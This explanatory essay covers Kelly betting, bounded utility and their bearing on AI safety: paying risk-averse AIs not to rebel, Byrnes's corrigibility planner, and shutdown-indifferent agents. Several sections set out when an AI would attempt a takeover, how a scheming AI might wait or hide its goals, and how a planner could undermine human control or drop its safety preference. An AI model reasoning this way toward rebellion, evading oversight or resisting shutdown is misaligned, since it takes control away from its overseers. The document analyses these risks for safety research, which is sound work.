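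Consumption generally has no turnpike, even where investment does. From the start, the agent has to decide how much to consume, when the amounts may still be small, so the whole shape of its consumption utility still matters. The investor's turnpike is therefore most reliable when nothing has value before the end. Wentworth needed the same restriction for his results about consistent choices.

### The Kelly dispute

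The 20% stake follows the Kelly criterion, a rule well known to gamblers and investors. John Kelly proposed it in 1956, recommending the bet that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Over many rounds, the agent's share of wins approaches 60%. At exactly 60%, its stock grows by about 2.0% per round if it stakes 20%, and by 1.5% if it stakes 10.1%. Staking 20% gives the fastest growth of any fixed share. The chance that the 20% plan is ahead of the 10.1% plan is about 70% after 100 rounds and 94% after 1,000, and it approaches 100% as the number of rounds grows.

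The best stake still depends on R however long the horizon, so not every agent should stake 20%. Samuelson (2011) makes this point in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a paper first published in 1971. A log bettor is "virtually certain" to finish richer over a long enough sequence, but for an agent with any constant R other than 1, the log strategy is worse than the best strategy at every horizon and never becomes a good approximation to it.

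The agent with R = 2 shows why. Its utility is −1/w, so it wants the average of 1/w to be as low as possible. If it stakes 20%, each round changes that average by a factor of

0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The plan typically multiplies the agent's stock by about 560 million over 1,000 rounds. But because the plan leaves expected utility unchanged, the agent considers it exactly as good as never betting. The 10.1% plan typically multiplies the stock by less than 4 million, but the agent considers it as good as multiplying its stock by about 26,000 for certain.

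With R = 3, the 20% plan is worse than not betting, and each extra round makes it worse. In an earlier paper, *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson argued against the idea that repeating a gamble cancels its risk.

These valuations depend on very unlikely runs. Eden and colleagues show that an agent with constant R can evaluate a long sequence of bets by considering a single share of wins, the one whose probability and effect on utility together outweigh those of any other share. For the agent with R = 2 and 20% stakes, that share is 50%. The chance of winning at most half of 1,000 rounds is about one in ten billion, but winning exactly half leaves only about a billionth of the starting stock. The loss of utility is large enough to offset its low probability.

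When each agent uses its own best stake, the decisive share of wins is 100% for R = 0, 60% for R = 1 and about 55% for R = 2. Each agent bets like a log bettor who expects to win that share of rounds. Only the agent with R = 1 plans for what will typically happen. Agents with R below 1 bet as if they will be unusually lucky, and agents with R above 1 bet as if they will be unusually unlucky.

This limits how much the agent would give up for information. Suppose someone offers to tell the agent in advance how many rounds it will win, though not which ones. Eden and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, an agent with constant R would not give up even a tiny fixed part of its growth per round to learn this, because it already plans for the share of wins that matters most to it. The information may still be worth something, but not enough to justify a loss that compounds every round.

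Kelly's supporters can accept all of this. The economist William Ziemba taught the method to investors and corresponded with Samuelson about it. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) agrees that the objections are correct in theory but defends the method's practical value. He describes 1,000 runs of a simulation, each with a starting fortune of 1,000 and 700 bets in a row. The average gain on each bet was 14% of the amount staked.

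| Strategy | Lowest result | Median result | Runs that finished ahead | Runs above 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 18 | 17,269 | 870 | 166 |
| Half Kelly | 145 | 8,043 | 954 | 1 |

Half Kelly means staking half the Kelly stake and keeping the rest in cash. It is roughly the best strategy for R = 2, which is why the R = 2 stake in the 60% bet is so close to 10%. The worst Kelly run lost 98% of the starting fortune despite 700 favourable bets. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* shows that a log strategy can need a great many rounds to establish its lead when the bets are risky, though a moderate number may be enough when risk is low.

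The dispute resurfaced on the discussion site LessWrong when SimonM (2021) argued, in *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, that the Kelly rule's appeal comes from repeated bets and not from anyone's utility function. One example is a stock that each day either rises by 50% or falls by 40%, with equal probability. It gains 5% a day on average, but one rise and one fall leave an investor with 90% of the original money. Someone who keeps everything in this stock will almost certainly lose nearly all of it eventually, and so has reason to invest only part of their money.

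Abram Demski (2021), in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, argues that nearly every case for the Kelly rule assumes logarithmic utility somewhere. An agent with linear utility accepts that it will almost certainly lose everything, because it cares only about the average result. Repeated betting gives an agent a reason to bet less only if it cares about the typical result. Maximising the median result over many rounds leads to the Kelly stake, but this is not the same as maximising expected utility. Demski raises a similar objection against Ole Peters's proposal to average growth over time instead of over possible outcomes. Measuring success by growth rate means comparing ratios of wealth, which already amounts to taking a logarithm.

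Even an agent focused on growth may not choose the Kelly stake. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides the average logarithmic growth by its standard deviation. By that measure, the best stake in the same 60% bet is zero.

A further reply, *A non logarithmic argument for Kelly*, points out that the choice between the Kelly stake and staking everything can depend on the order in which we take limits. Suppose many copies of the agent that stakes everything each play their own game. If we fix the number of rounds and let the number of copies grow, their average wealth approaches 1.2 raised to the number of rounds. If we fix the number of copies and let the rounds continue, every copy eventually goes broke. Both orders are mathematically valid, and which one to use depends on the question we are asking.

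Wentworth, in the comments under SimonM's essay, asks what the agents that do well have in common, rather than whether every agent that maximises expected utility does well. If "doing well" means having high typical wealth over the long run, the successful agents will behave as if they have logarithmic utility. Demski accepts that this is the better way to look at it. Wentworth's argument is a reason to expect Kelly-like behaviour from agents that have survived a long process of selection, but it doesn't give an agent with R = 2 any reason to change its bets.

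The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Kelly's result identifies the plan that finishes ahead in almost every run. An agent's expected utility also depends on how far behind that plan finishes in the remaining runs. As the horizon lengthens, those runs become rarer but the shortfall in them grows, and R determines which effect is larger.

### An agent that never cashes in

The shape of the utility function matters even without risk. Suppose an agent has a stake that grows by 5% per period with certainty. The agent can cash it in once, whenever it chooses, and gets utility only from doing so. It discounts future utility by a factor of γ = 0.99 per period.

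If its utility is linear, cashing in a starting stake of w after t periods is worth

0.99ᵗ × 1.05ᵗ × w = 1.0395ᵗ × w.

This always increases with t, so whenever the agent considers cashing in, it does better to wait another period. There is no best time to stop, and an agent that always takes the better option waits forever and gets nothing. Its stake always has great instrumental value, but the agent never exchanges it for the only thing it values for its own sake.

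This happens only if the agent is patient. With γ below 1/1.05, or about 0.952, it would cash in immediately. A deadline would also solve the problem, since the agent would cash in on the last possible date. If the stake had more than about a 3.8% chance of vanishing each period, the agent would also do better to cash in than to wait.

Now suppose the agent's utility is logarithmic, and its starting stake is about 2.72, so that log w = 1. Cashing in after t periods is worth

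0.99ᵗ × (1 + 0.0488t),

where 0.0488 is the logarithm of 1.05. Each period of waiting adds the same 0.0488 to the logarithm, but costs 1% of a total that keeps growing. The cost overtakes the gain after 79 periods, when the stake has grown to about 128. The table compares this agent with two others that start with the same stake.

| Utility | Cashes in at γ = 0.99 | Cashes in at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
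| w | Never | Never |
| log w | After 79 periods | After 979 periods |
| 1 − 1/w | After 16 periods | After 60 periods |

An agent with logarithmic utility can cash in reasonably early, even though its utility has no upper limit, because that utility grows more slowly than the discount factor shrinks. A more patient agent waits longer, and one that didn't discount at all would never cash in.

The answer also depends on where utility is zero. In the repeated bet, adding a constant to the utility function changes nothing, but here the agent compares cashing in with waiting, which gives it a utility of 0. Since log w is 0 at w = 1, we have assumed that cashing in a stake of 1 is no better than never cashing in. If we measured in hundredths of a unit, a stake whose logarithm is now 1 would have a logarithm of about 5.6, and the formula would have the agent cash in at once. The new units would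 describe a different agent, one that gets more utility from what it already has and so has more to lose by waiting.

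## What changes when the agent's utility has a ceiling?

In the last example, the agent with utility 1 − 1/w cashed in well before the agent with utility log w. Its utility can never exceed 1, so it has less and less to gain by waiting. But a ceiling on utility doesn't always limit how far ahead an agent looks or how much it wants.

### Four kinds of bound

People who call an agent "bounded" may mean any of four things:

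- *Reward per step.* If no step can give more than 1, an agent with γ = 0.99 can never collect a total of more than 100. Without discounting, the total can still grow forever.
- *Total utility.* No course of events, however long or good, is worth more than some fixed amount.
- *Appetite for resources.* Beyond some amount of money, energy or computing power, more is of little or no use to the agent.
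- *Computing power.* The agent can work out only so much, so it can't always find the best plan.

An agent can have any of these without the others. A weak chess program may still aim to win every game. A poet who wants to handwrite as many poems as possible may have no ceiling on utility but little use for money. The investor with utility −1/w has a ceiling on utility but always wants more resources.

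### When a ceiling works like discounting

Suppose total utility is a weighted sum of rewards,

U = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …,

where each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. Everything that happens after step T can then change U by at most the sum of the remaining weights, and that sum shrinks to zero as T grows. There is always a date after which the whole of the future, however long, hardly matters.

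Ordinary discounting is one example. At γ = 0.99, the future beyond step 459 carries less than 1% of the total weight, and the future beyond step 917 less than 0.01%. The weights can also shrink more slowly. If they are proportional to 1/t², the future's share falls below 1% after 61 steps but takes about 6,080 steps to fall below 0.01%. No agent of this kind can give every step of an endless future the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity.

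A ceiling has this effect only because the utility is a weighted sum. An agent whose utility is its long-run average reward also has utility between 0 and 1, but it is entirely far-sighted.

An agent can also add up its rewards without discounting and then apply a curve to the total, such as 1 − e^(−total). Its utility is the same whether a reward comes now or in a thousand steps. But once it has collected a total of 5, later rewards can add at most 0.007 to its utility. Future rewards matter less to this agent as its total grows, and if it has received nothing so far, the distant future matters as much as the present.

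### A gambler who only wants to double

The agent is again offered an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, and it can play as many rounds as it likes. This time, its utility is 1 if it finishes with at least twice the money it started with, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose it makes equal bets until it has either doubled its stake or lost it all. If each bet is 1/n of the starting stake, it has to get n wins ahead before it falls n losses behind. The chance of that is

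1/(1 + (2/3)ⁿ),

where 2/3 is the chance of losing a round divided by the chance of winning one.

| Each bet, as a share of the starting stake | Chance of doubling | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 60% | 1 |
| Half | 69.2% | 3.8 |
| A tenth | 98.3% | 48 |
| A twentieth | 99.97% | 100 |

The agent needs a long horizon to be this careful. With only one or two rounds, it can't do better than staking everything on a single bet. With three, it can start by betting half of what it has and raise its chance of doubling to 64.8%. Extra rounds make no such difference to the linear agent.

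Once the capped agent has doubled its stake, it has no reason to bet again. A long horizon makes it cautious, and then content.

### The price of near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a very capable AI would ever be content in this way. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI whose only goal is for one particular car to be red. The AI could paint the car quickly, then keep using energy to make extra sure that it is red and to build defences so that nobody can ever paint it blue.

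If this AI is 99.9% sure of success, getting to 99.99% adds only 0.0009 to its expected utility. But if it has no other use for its resources, even that gain justifies using all of them.

When an agent has a simple yes-or-no goal, how much it wants extra resources depends on how quickly they reduce its chance of failure. Suppose that chance is 1/w when the agent has w units of resources. Its expected utility is then 1 − 1/w, so it values resources just as an investor with R = 2 values money, and it always has a use for twice as much. If each extra unit instead cuts the chance of failure by the same proportion, its expected utility has the form 1 − e^(−αw), and its appetite for resources fades much faster. The goal is equally simple in both cases, and the appetite for resources comes from the agent's environment.

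The most obvious thing that could stop the agent from acquiring more resources is the utility it loses by doing so. If it loses c for each unit, and its chance of failure with w units is 1/w, it stops at w = 1/√c. When c is one millionth, it acquires 1,000 units and has a 99.9% chance of success. It would go on to 99.99% only if c fell to one hundred-millionth.

Delay also makes success worth less to an agent that discounts future rewards. If the gambler discounts at γ = 0.99 per round, the best fixed bet size is a fifth of its starting stake, which gives it an 88.4% chance of doubling that stake. At γ = 0.999, the best size is an eleventh, which gives it a 98.9% chance. A more patient agent therefore accepts a longer wait for a better chance of success. A drawback restrains an agent only if the agent cares about it, so harm to other people won't stop an agent that gives it no weight.

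### Satisficing and laziness

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. Turner has proved that satisficers also tend to seek power, meaning they do so for most rearrangements of any utility function, even though they may seem to have no reason to chase the last fraction of a per cent. In this result, the agent sets a threshold and picks with equal probability from all outcomes whose expected utility reaches it.

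The three-outcome version of Pac-Man shows why lowering a satisficer's threshold doesn't make it more likely to survive. The game ends in death, a cherry or an apple, and these endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in one of six possible orders. With a threshold of 10, the satisficer is a maximiser and survives in four of the six orders. With a threshold of 0, it accepts any ending and picks a fruit two times in three. With a threshold of 5, its chance of survival, averaged over the six orders, is also two in three. The chance is the same at every threshold because two of the three endings involve survival.

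The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must choose at random among *outcomes*, not moves, because an agent that moved at random would soon run into a ghost. As in the earlier theorems, the options that come with power must include copies of the options without it, and Thorstad's objection to counting possible goals applies here too. The agent must also have no built-in bias towards the less powerful options. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a satisficer that does nothing whenever that is good enough, but such an agent is useless for any task that requires it to act.

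Designers could try to limit the agent's effort instead. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a lazy agent might build a hard-working servant to do everything for it, and that a more capable agent can change more of the world with the same effort. They expect training to produce only a surface habit of laziness that would not last as the AI became more capable. A companion page, *Can we just make it lazy?*, says that companies have little reason to sell lazy AIs.

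No experiment supports these predictions yet. The argument about the servant also assumes that the agent counts only its own effort. If it counted all the effort anyone made on its behalf, it would save nothing by delegating. The designers would then have to define "on its behalf" well enough that a clever agent couldn't get around the definition.

### A sure 1% or a gamble for everything

A ceiling makes the most difference when an agent has something to lose. Suppose an agent can either take 1% of all resources for certain or gamble, getting everything if it wins and nothing if it loses. Let its utility be 1 if it has everything and 0 if it has nothing.

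As with Tarsney's bids for power, the agent gambles only if its chance of winning is higher than the value of what it would give up. If it would give up 1% of all resources, this threshold is 1% for a linear agent and 95% for an agent that is 95% satisfied by that 1%. If the agent doubts that it will receive the 1%, we multiply the threshold by the probability it assigns to receiving it.

| Agent | Threshold if it fully trusts the offer | Threshold if it trusts the offer 80% |
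|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 0.8% |
| 95% satisfied by the offer | 95% | 76% |

The same arithmetic applies to another argument from Yudkowsky and Soares, who point out that if even one of an AI's many preferences is insatiable, its preferences as a whole are insatiable. Suppose 90% of an agent's utility comes from something that needs few resources and that it already has, and the other 10% rises in proportion to its share of all resources. The agent will always want more. But if it would lose what it has by trying and failing to take everything, it will try only when its chance of success is above 90%.

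The part of the agent's utility that can never be satisfied therefore matters most when the agent can get more at almost no risk, or when failure would leave the easily satisfied part untouched. Yudkowsky and Soares have the first case in mind, with an AI so capable that people could hardly stop it.

### Paying AI agents to cooperate

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes using this difference by training AIs to treat money and computing power as having steeply diminishing value. The AIs could have any terminal values, and if those turned out to be bad, people could pay the AIs not to rebel.

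The running example is an AI with utility 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. It believes that a rebellion would succeed half the time and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also believes there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. An offer of x dollars is enough if

0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which works out at about $394. Spread over time, that is about ten cents a day. With the same doubts, a linear AI would want 98% of all resources.

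Without a ceiling on its utility, some prize would always be big enough to make the AI rebel, however small its chance of success. Like the earlier agent with utility 1 − e^(−w), the AI wouldn't become more willing to take risks as it got richer. If it dislikes each of a set of independent gambles, it also dislikes the whole set.

A fairly wide range of risk-aversion coefficients would work. Lowering the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the price to $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks could still be worth paying for very capable work. An AI can also be too risk-averse. If the coefficient were above about 0.072, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than take the 51% chance of $394.

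The utility function has a ceiling but no floor. A loss of $2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, so the AI would turn down an almost certain fortune to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that loss. It might therefore want to take over to prevent disasters. Forethought replies that payment lets the AI soften disasters, which the AI values nearly as highly as preventing them. In one example, a disaster has a 20% chance of happening unless a takeover succeeds. Rebelling leaves a 10% chance of a disaster that the AI can't soften, compared with 9.8% if it cooperates, so it narrowly prefers to cooperate.

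The proposal concedes that such an AI may still refuse an instruction that makes a very unlikely disaster a thousand times more likely. It advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) starts from preferences an AI may already have by accident. For example, an AI trained on scores may come to want high scores. Developers could give it a high score after every task, as long as they hadn't caught it doing anything dangerous. The essay compares this to feeding people who might otherwise steal to eat.

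Developers would look for a reward that the AI values as much as, say, a 99% chance of getting what it most wants among things that are easy to provide. An AI with only easily satisfied preferences would then rebel only if its chance of success were above 99% of its confidence in receiving the reward. But if an AI's preferences are 90% easily satisfied and 10% ambitious, satisfying the larger part leaves the ambitious part to determine everything else it does, though the AI still has a strong reason not to get caught.

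Redwood Research also expects AIs to be reluctant to reveal what they want. In a small trial, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having such preferences, though in one of two conversations it reluctantly chose a donation to charity.

### Objections to the deals

Neither proposal claims to work on an AI that is nearly certain it can win. In *Risk averse AIs*, a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's proposal, one commenter argues that the most cautious plan for a strong enough AI is to take over decisively, so that people can't interfere with what it has. Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the proposal, calculates that the example AI with a guaranteed $800 would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. Thornley accepts that some later AI may reach that level of confidence, but hopes that people could first pay weaker ones for safety research and evidence of misalignment.

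Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects in the same discussion that people might learn more from reckless AIs. A failed takeover would be far more convincing evidence of danger than an AI that accepted a deal, while a cautious AI might wait until it was stronger. Thornley answers that an AI won't attempt a takeover unless it has some chance of success, so getting this evidence would mean risking a successful one. Greenblatt agrees that risk-averse AIs would probably be better than risk-neutral ones, but worries that very cautious scheming AIs might not risk making deals either. Developers may also refuse to deploy models that accept deals and keep training until they get one that doesn't, which could select for worse motives.

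An AI might also reveal that it is misaligned just by negotiating. One suggestion in the discussion of Alexa Pan's *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) is to tell every AI to bargain as if it were misaligned, and to express all offers in money, so that bargaining reveals as little as possible about its goals.

### What today's models do with gambles

The St. Petersburg game is an old test of whether people value money without limit. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds 1 to the average prize, so the average is infinite. The game is worth 21 to a player who has no use for more than 2²⁰, or about a million.

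*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 language models on the game, and most made low bids, much as people do. But it finds that these bids can arise without human-like reasoning. A model may have learned only that sensible answers to such questions are usually small numbers.

In simpler gambles, newer models mostly choose by the average payoff. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at about 9.3, and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which counts as exactly risk-neutral in this test. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 was even more so and often refused to choose. Greater capability therefore doesn't necessarily bring risk neutrality.

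Choices between a small sure amount and a gamble on a larger one reveal little about whether an agent's utility has a ceiling. Mikaelson and colleagues note that someone who takes the sure amount may dislike risk or may just have no use for the larger one. An agent that is nearly risk-neutral in these choices may also have a ceiling far above the stakes. For example, an AI can be roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, yet prefer a 51% chance of $3.94 million to a 50% chance of the universe.

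An agent's circumstances can also make it cautious. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent forced to stop when its resources run out can become risk-averse or risk-seeking for that reason alone. The person it works for may not face the same threat, and may want it to behave differently.

### Can training put in a ceiling?

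Developers can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world, so they would have to train it on small gambles and hope that the training generalised to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. Before training, the model chose the safe "cooperate" option in about 2% of gambles with astronomical stakes. After training on worked answers to low-stakes gambles, it did so in about 65%, but it still failed to choose the safe option about a third of the time.

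Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead gave models a character, using short first-person descriptions of an agent with the $394 AI's attitude to money. One copy of a model had the description in its prompt, and a second copy learned to respond the same way without it. The training included no menus of options with numerical probabilities, which are what the test uses.

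When the test format changed, the best character-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained on the original format. On Gemma, the other model family, the older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious and turned down gambles that the described agent would have accepted.

All of these tests used hypothetical choices. Greenblatt doubts that the training would carry over to an AI that was already badly misaligned, and thinks this is probably the most important point in dispute. Thornley hopes that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it develops any plan to deceive its trainers.

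The character training had a side effect that matters over long horizons: all four models Dhoot and colleagues trained became more inclined to prefer earlier rewards. The description did not require this, since an agent can have a ceiling on the value of money and still be perfectly patient. The models seem to have learned a broader character than the formula specified, one that combines impatience with caution about risk.

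## What if the agent also cares how an outcome is reached?

A ceiling on utility limits how much an agent wants from an outcome, but the agent may still judge every plan by its outcome alone. Bob wants to get out of debt and to act honourably along the way, so he also judges a plan by the actions it requires.

In 2021, Byrnes distinguished preferences purely about future states from all other preferences. An agent whose preferences are purely about future states chooses between courses of action by comparing how the world will be after each one is over, usually long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens in the meantime. An agent can care purely about future states at more than one date, for example by wanting diamonds in the year 3000 and paperclips in the year 4000.

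Suppose Bob can clear his debt in three years by working overtime, or in one year by cheating a friend. If he only wanted to be solvent and honourable ten years from now, cheating might be the better plan, since he would have nine years to become honourable again. Bob rejects it because he wants to act honourably this year too.

Swapping foods in a circle, as the agent with the cookie, the carrot and the pizza does, makes no sense for someone who cares only about what they end up eating. But it can make sense for a restaurant customer who enjoys making the waiter run to and from the kitchen and is happy to pay a cent per swap.

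### A planner with two scores

Byrnes was looking for a way to make an AI corrigible. Such an AI would let people correct it or switch it off, and would repair a broken off switch, but wouldn't try to get itself switched off. Byrnes doubted that any utility function over future states could produce all of this behaviour. The condition "people can switch the AI off when they want to" applies to a whole period of time, and an AI could violate it for years without leaving any trace in the final state.

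Byrnes therefore sketched a planner that wants paperclips but scores each plan both on how well it matches the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and on how well it matches "the humans will remain in control". The planner combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both. The word "remain" is essential because an AI could ensure that humans *ultimately wind up* in control by taking control away now and handing it back much later.

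The way the planner combines the scores matters too. Suppose it has three plans, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Paperclips | Humans remain in control | Average, equal weights | Average, 80% on paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a supervised factory | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.59 |
| Seize control and return it later | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The supervised factory scores higher with equal weights, but seizing control scores higher once paperclips have more than about 63% of the weight. If the paperclip score had no ceiling, enough paperclips could outweigh the loss of control whatever the weights. Rejecting every plan with a low control score would prevent this, provided the planner scores control correctly.

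Byrnes points out that people already plan with ideas of this kind. "Going to the football game" covers what someone does now, what will happen at the ground and what will follow, and people can easily tell which plans fit it. People also have both kinds of preference, and this has not stopped them from inventing rocket engines. Byrnes accepts that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control, but regards this as an unavoidable drawback of the second preference.

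### Would the second preference survive?

A familiar objection is that preferences over whole trajectories can fit any behaviour. Byrnes agrees, but in the sketch the preferences are part of the planning procedure, so nobody has to infer them from behaviour. The type of preference also affects how we should expect an agent to behave. An agent with settled preferences about the world ten years from now would almost certainly seek power. An agent that cares about the next five seconds, and gets new preferences every five seconds, would look much less goal-directed.

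A more practical objection is that a planner whose plans need a high control score would search for plans that get one, including some that score well without preserving human control. Designers can stop a chess program from making illegal moves because the rules are simple enough to build into its list of options, but nobody can list in advance every way of undermining human control, and a more capable planner will think of more of them. Byrnes calls this a hard and open problem. One possible safeguard is for the planner to give lower scores to plans that lead to situations where its concepts stop making sense, or to ask a person about them.

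The AI might also rewrite itself, or build a successor, without the second preference. Byrnes replies that the planner would reject a plan to do this because it would score very poorly on human control. That reply doesn't cover accidental changes. One critic also worries that the concept of humans remaining in control may be inconsistent. If so, the AI might make a series of trades that each look acceptable, until the paperclip goal alone determines the result. The AI could try to repair the concept first, but it would have to think hard about how the concept fails, and this might weaken its attachment to the old version before it had a better one.

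Byrnes described earlier research on corrigibility as a search for a utility function over future states. A reader pointed out that three of the main papers used something broader. The first defines reward over histories, the second gives a reward at every time step, and the third, from 2015, defines utility over an action, an observation and a second action. Byrnes accepted the correction for the first paper but still sees a difference, because none of that work used loose, learned concepts like "going to the football game". But the correction shows that replacing states with histories isn't enough to make an AI corrigible.

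A longer debate in 2025 narrowed the disagreement. Byrnes's critics said they expected advanced AI to have a utility function over whole trajectories of the universe, and had never expected it to care only about the far future. They objected that Byrnes hadn't written such a function down. Anyone who tried, they argued, would find that a suitable function was complicated, so an AI would be unlikely to learn it. Without an explicit trade-off between results and control, it is also easy to imagine a different balance in each situation and conclude that the design always works.

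Byrnes answered that the utility function can include any trade-off between the two. Both sides expected advanced AI to have some mixture of preferences about results and about other things, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to get a safe mixture.

Byrnes has no formal definition of "the humans remain in control", and doubts that anyone else has one. The sketch was a reply to people who thought the whole approach impossible, so it didn't need to be a finished design. But without a definition, nobody can prove that the planner is safe. By 2025, Byrnes had become somewhat more sceptical of this line of research.

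### Paths that no single discount rate fits

One formal result about preferences over paths is that the standard model, with a reward for each step and a fixed discount rate γ, can't represent all the preferences that seem reasonable.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Silviu Pitis, describes an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down to the next path but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps.

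These figures don't look irrational, but no fixed-γ model with one state for each path can reproduce them all. A model that fits the high path and the four mixed routes gives the low path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20. It therefore wrongly ranks the middle path above the low one, and changing γ doesn't help.

But γ has to be the same everywhere. Suppose an agent stays where it is for one step and then follows one of two plans. The reward for that step is the same either way, so waiting multiplies the difference in value between the plans by γ. If waiting shrinks this difference by a tenth on the high path but halves it on the middle path, no single γ fits both.

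Starting from seven axioms about rational planning, Pitis derives a more general rule:

V(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) × (expected value of what follows).

In Pitis's model, the discount factor γ depends on the state and the action. It can exceed 1 for a while, as long as the agent discounts the future in the long run. Pitis proves that there is always a model with a fixed γ that values the best plan correctly, though it may misvalue other plans. Someone who saw only the agent's best behaviour could therefore explain it with a fixed γ and still misjudge how bad its mistakes would be.

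Even a full trajectory may leave out part of how an agent reached an outcome. If a driver overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody, the trajectory contains no accident. To compare it with a cautious driver's trajectory, we have to decide whether to judge what happened or what could have happened. Pitis avoids this problem by defining preferences over a starting state and a plan for every contingency, so the risks count as well as the result.

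### When the patient objective takes over

An agent that cares about both results and conduct may be more patient about one than the other. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) examines this problem with an agent that can either work or play at each step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5, discounted at γ = 0.5, and working gives a reward of 0.3, discounted at γ = 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted totals.

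| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the agent repeats the calculation tomorrow, it will get the same answer and put work off again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

To carry out its best plan, the agent has to treat tomorrow differently from today, even though its situation will look the same. Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose we want the combined agent to obey the usual axioms of expected utility, stick to its plans, and be indifferent between two options whenever they are equally good under each of its objectives. If the objectives can have different discount rates, meeting all these conditions requires a reward that depends on history, not just on the current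 state and action.

The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. The agent then plays at step t only if 0.5 × 0.5ᵗ is more than 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ, which is true only at t = 0.

| Steps elapsed | Weight on play | Weight on work | Work's share of the weight | Reward that play would need to match work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 64% | 0.54 |
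| 5 | 0.031 | 0.590 | 95% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.349 | 99.7% | 107 |

Both weights shrink, but the weight on play shrinks much faster. After ten steps, the agent would interrupt its work only if playing gave a reward of over 107, even though working still gives only 0.3. To do this, the agent needs to remember only one extra number for each objective, rather than its whole history.

Under this solution, the agent always acts on the preferences it had at the first step. Pitis suggests a compromise in which the old weights gradually give way to new ones. In one example, the agent slowly comes to value playing every ten steps. Sticking to its original plan forever is worth 3.200 by its original standards. If the old weights fade by 2% per step, the agent works for 50 steps after its first bout of play and then starts playing every ten steps, which is worth 3.198 by the same standards.

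The same arithmetic applies to a planner like the one Byrnes describes. Suppose it discounts human control at γ = 0.9 per step and paperclips at γ = 0.99. If it sticks to its first plan, the weight on paperclips relative to control grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, or nearly 14,000 over 100 steps. The concern for control lasts only if the agent discounts control no more steeply than paperclips, or if something keeps restoring the weight on control. Restoring that weight brings back the procrastinator's problem, because the agent will disagree tomorrow with the plan it makes today.

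### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A narrower requirement than "the humans will remain in control" might be easier to define and to train. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes one that concerns only shutdown. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where the length of a trajectory is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent must meet two conditions:

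- It has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. For example, an agent that likes paperclips would prefer making six to making five before a shutdown at step 10, but would have no preference between either of these and making a million before a shutdown at step 20.

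No utility function can represent such preferences. The million paperclips would need the same utility as both the five and the six, but six must have more utility than five. Decision theorists call preferences like these *incomplete*. Thornley argues that they are ordinary. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley's agent is more extreme, because no improvement to a trajectory, however large, makes the agent prefer it to one of a different length.

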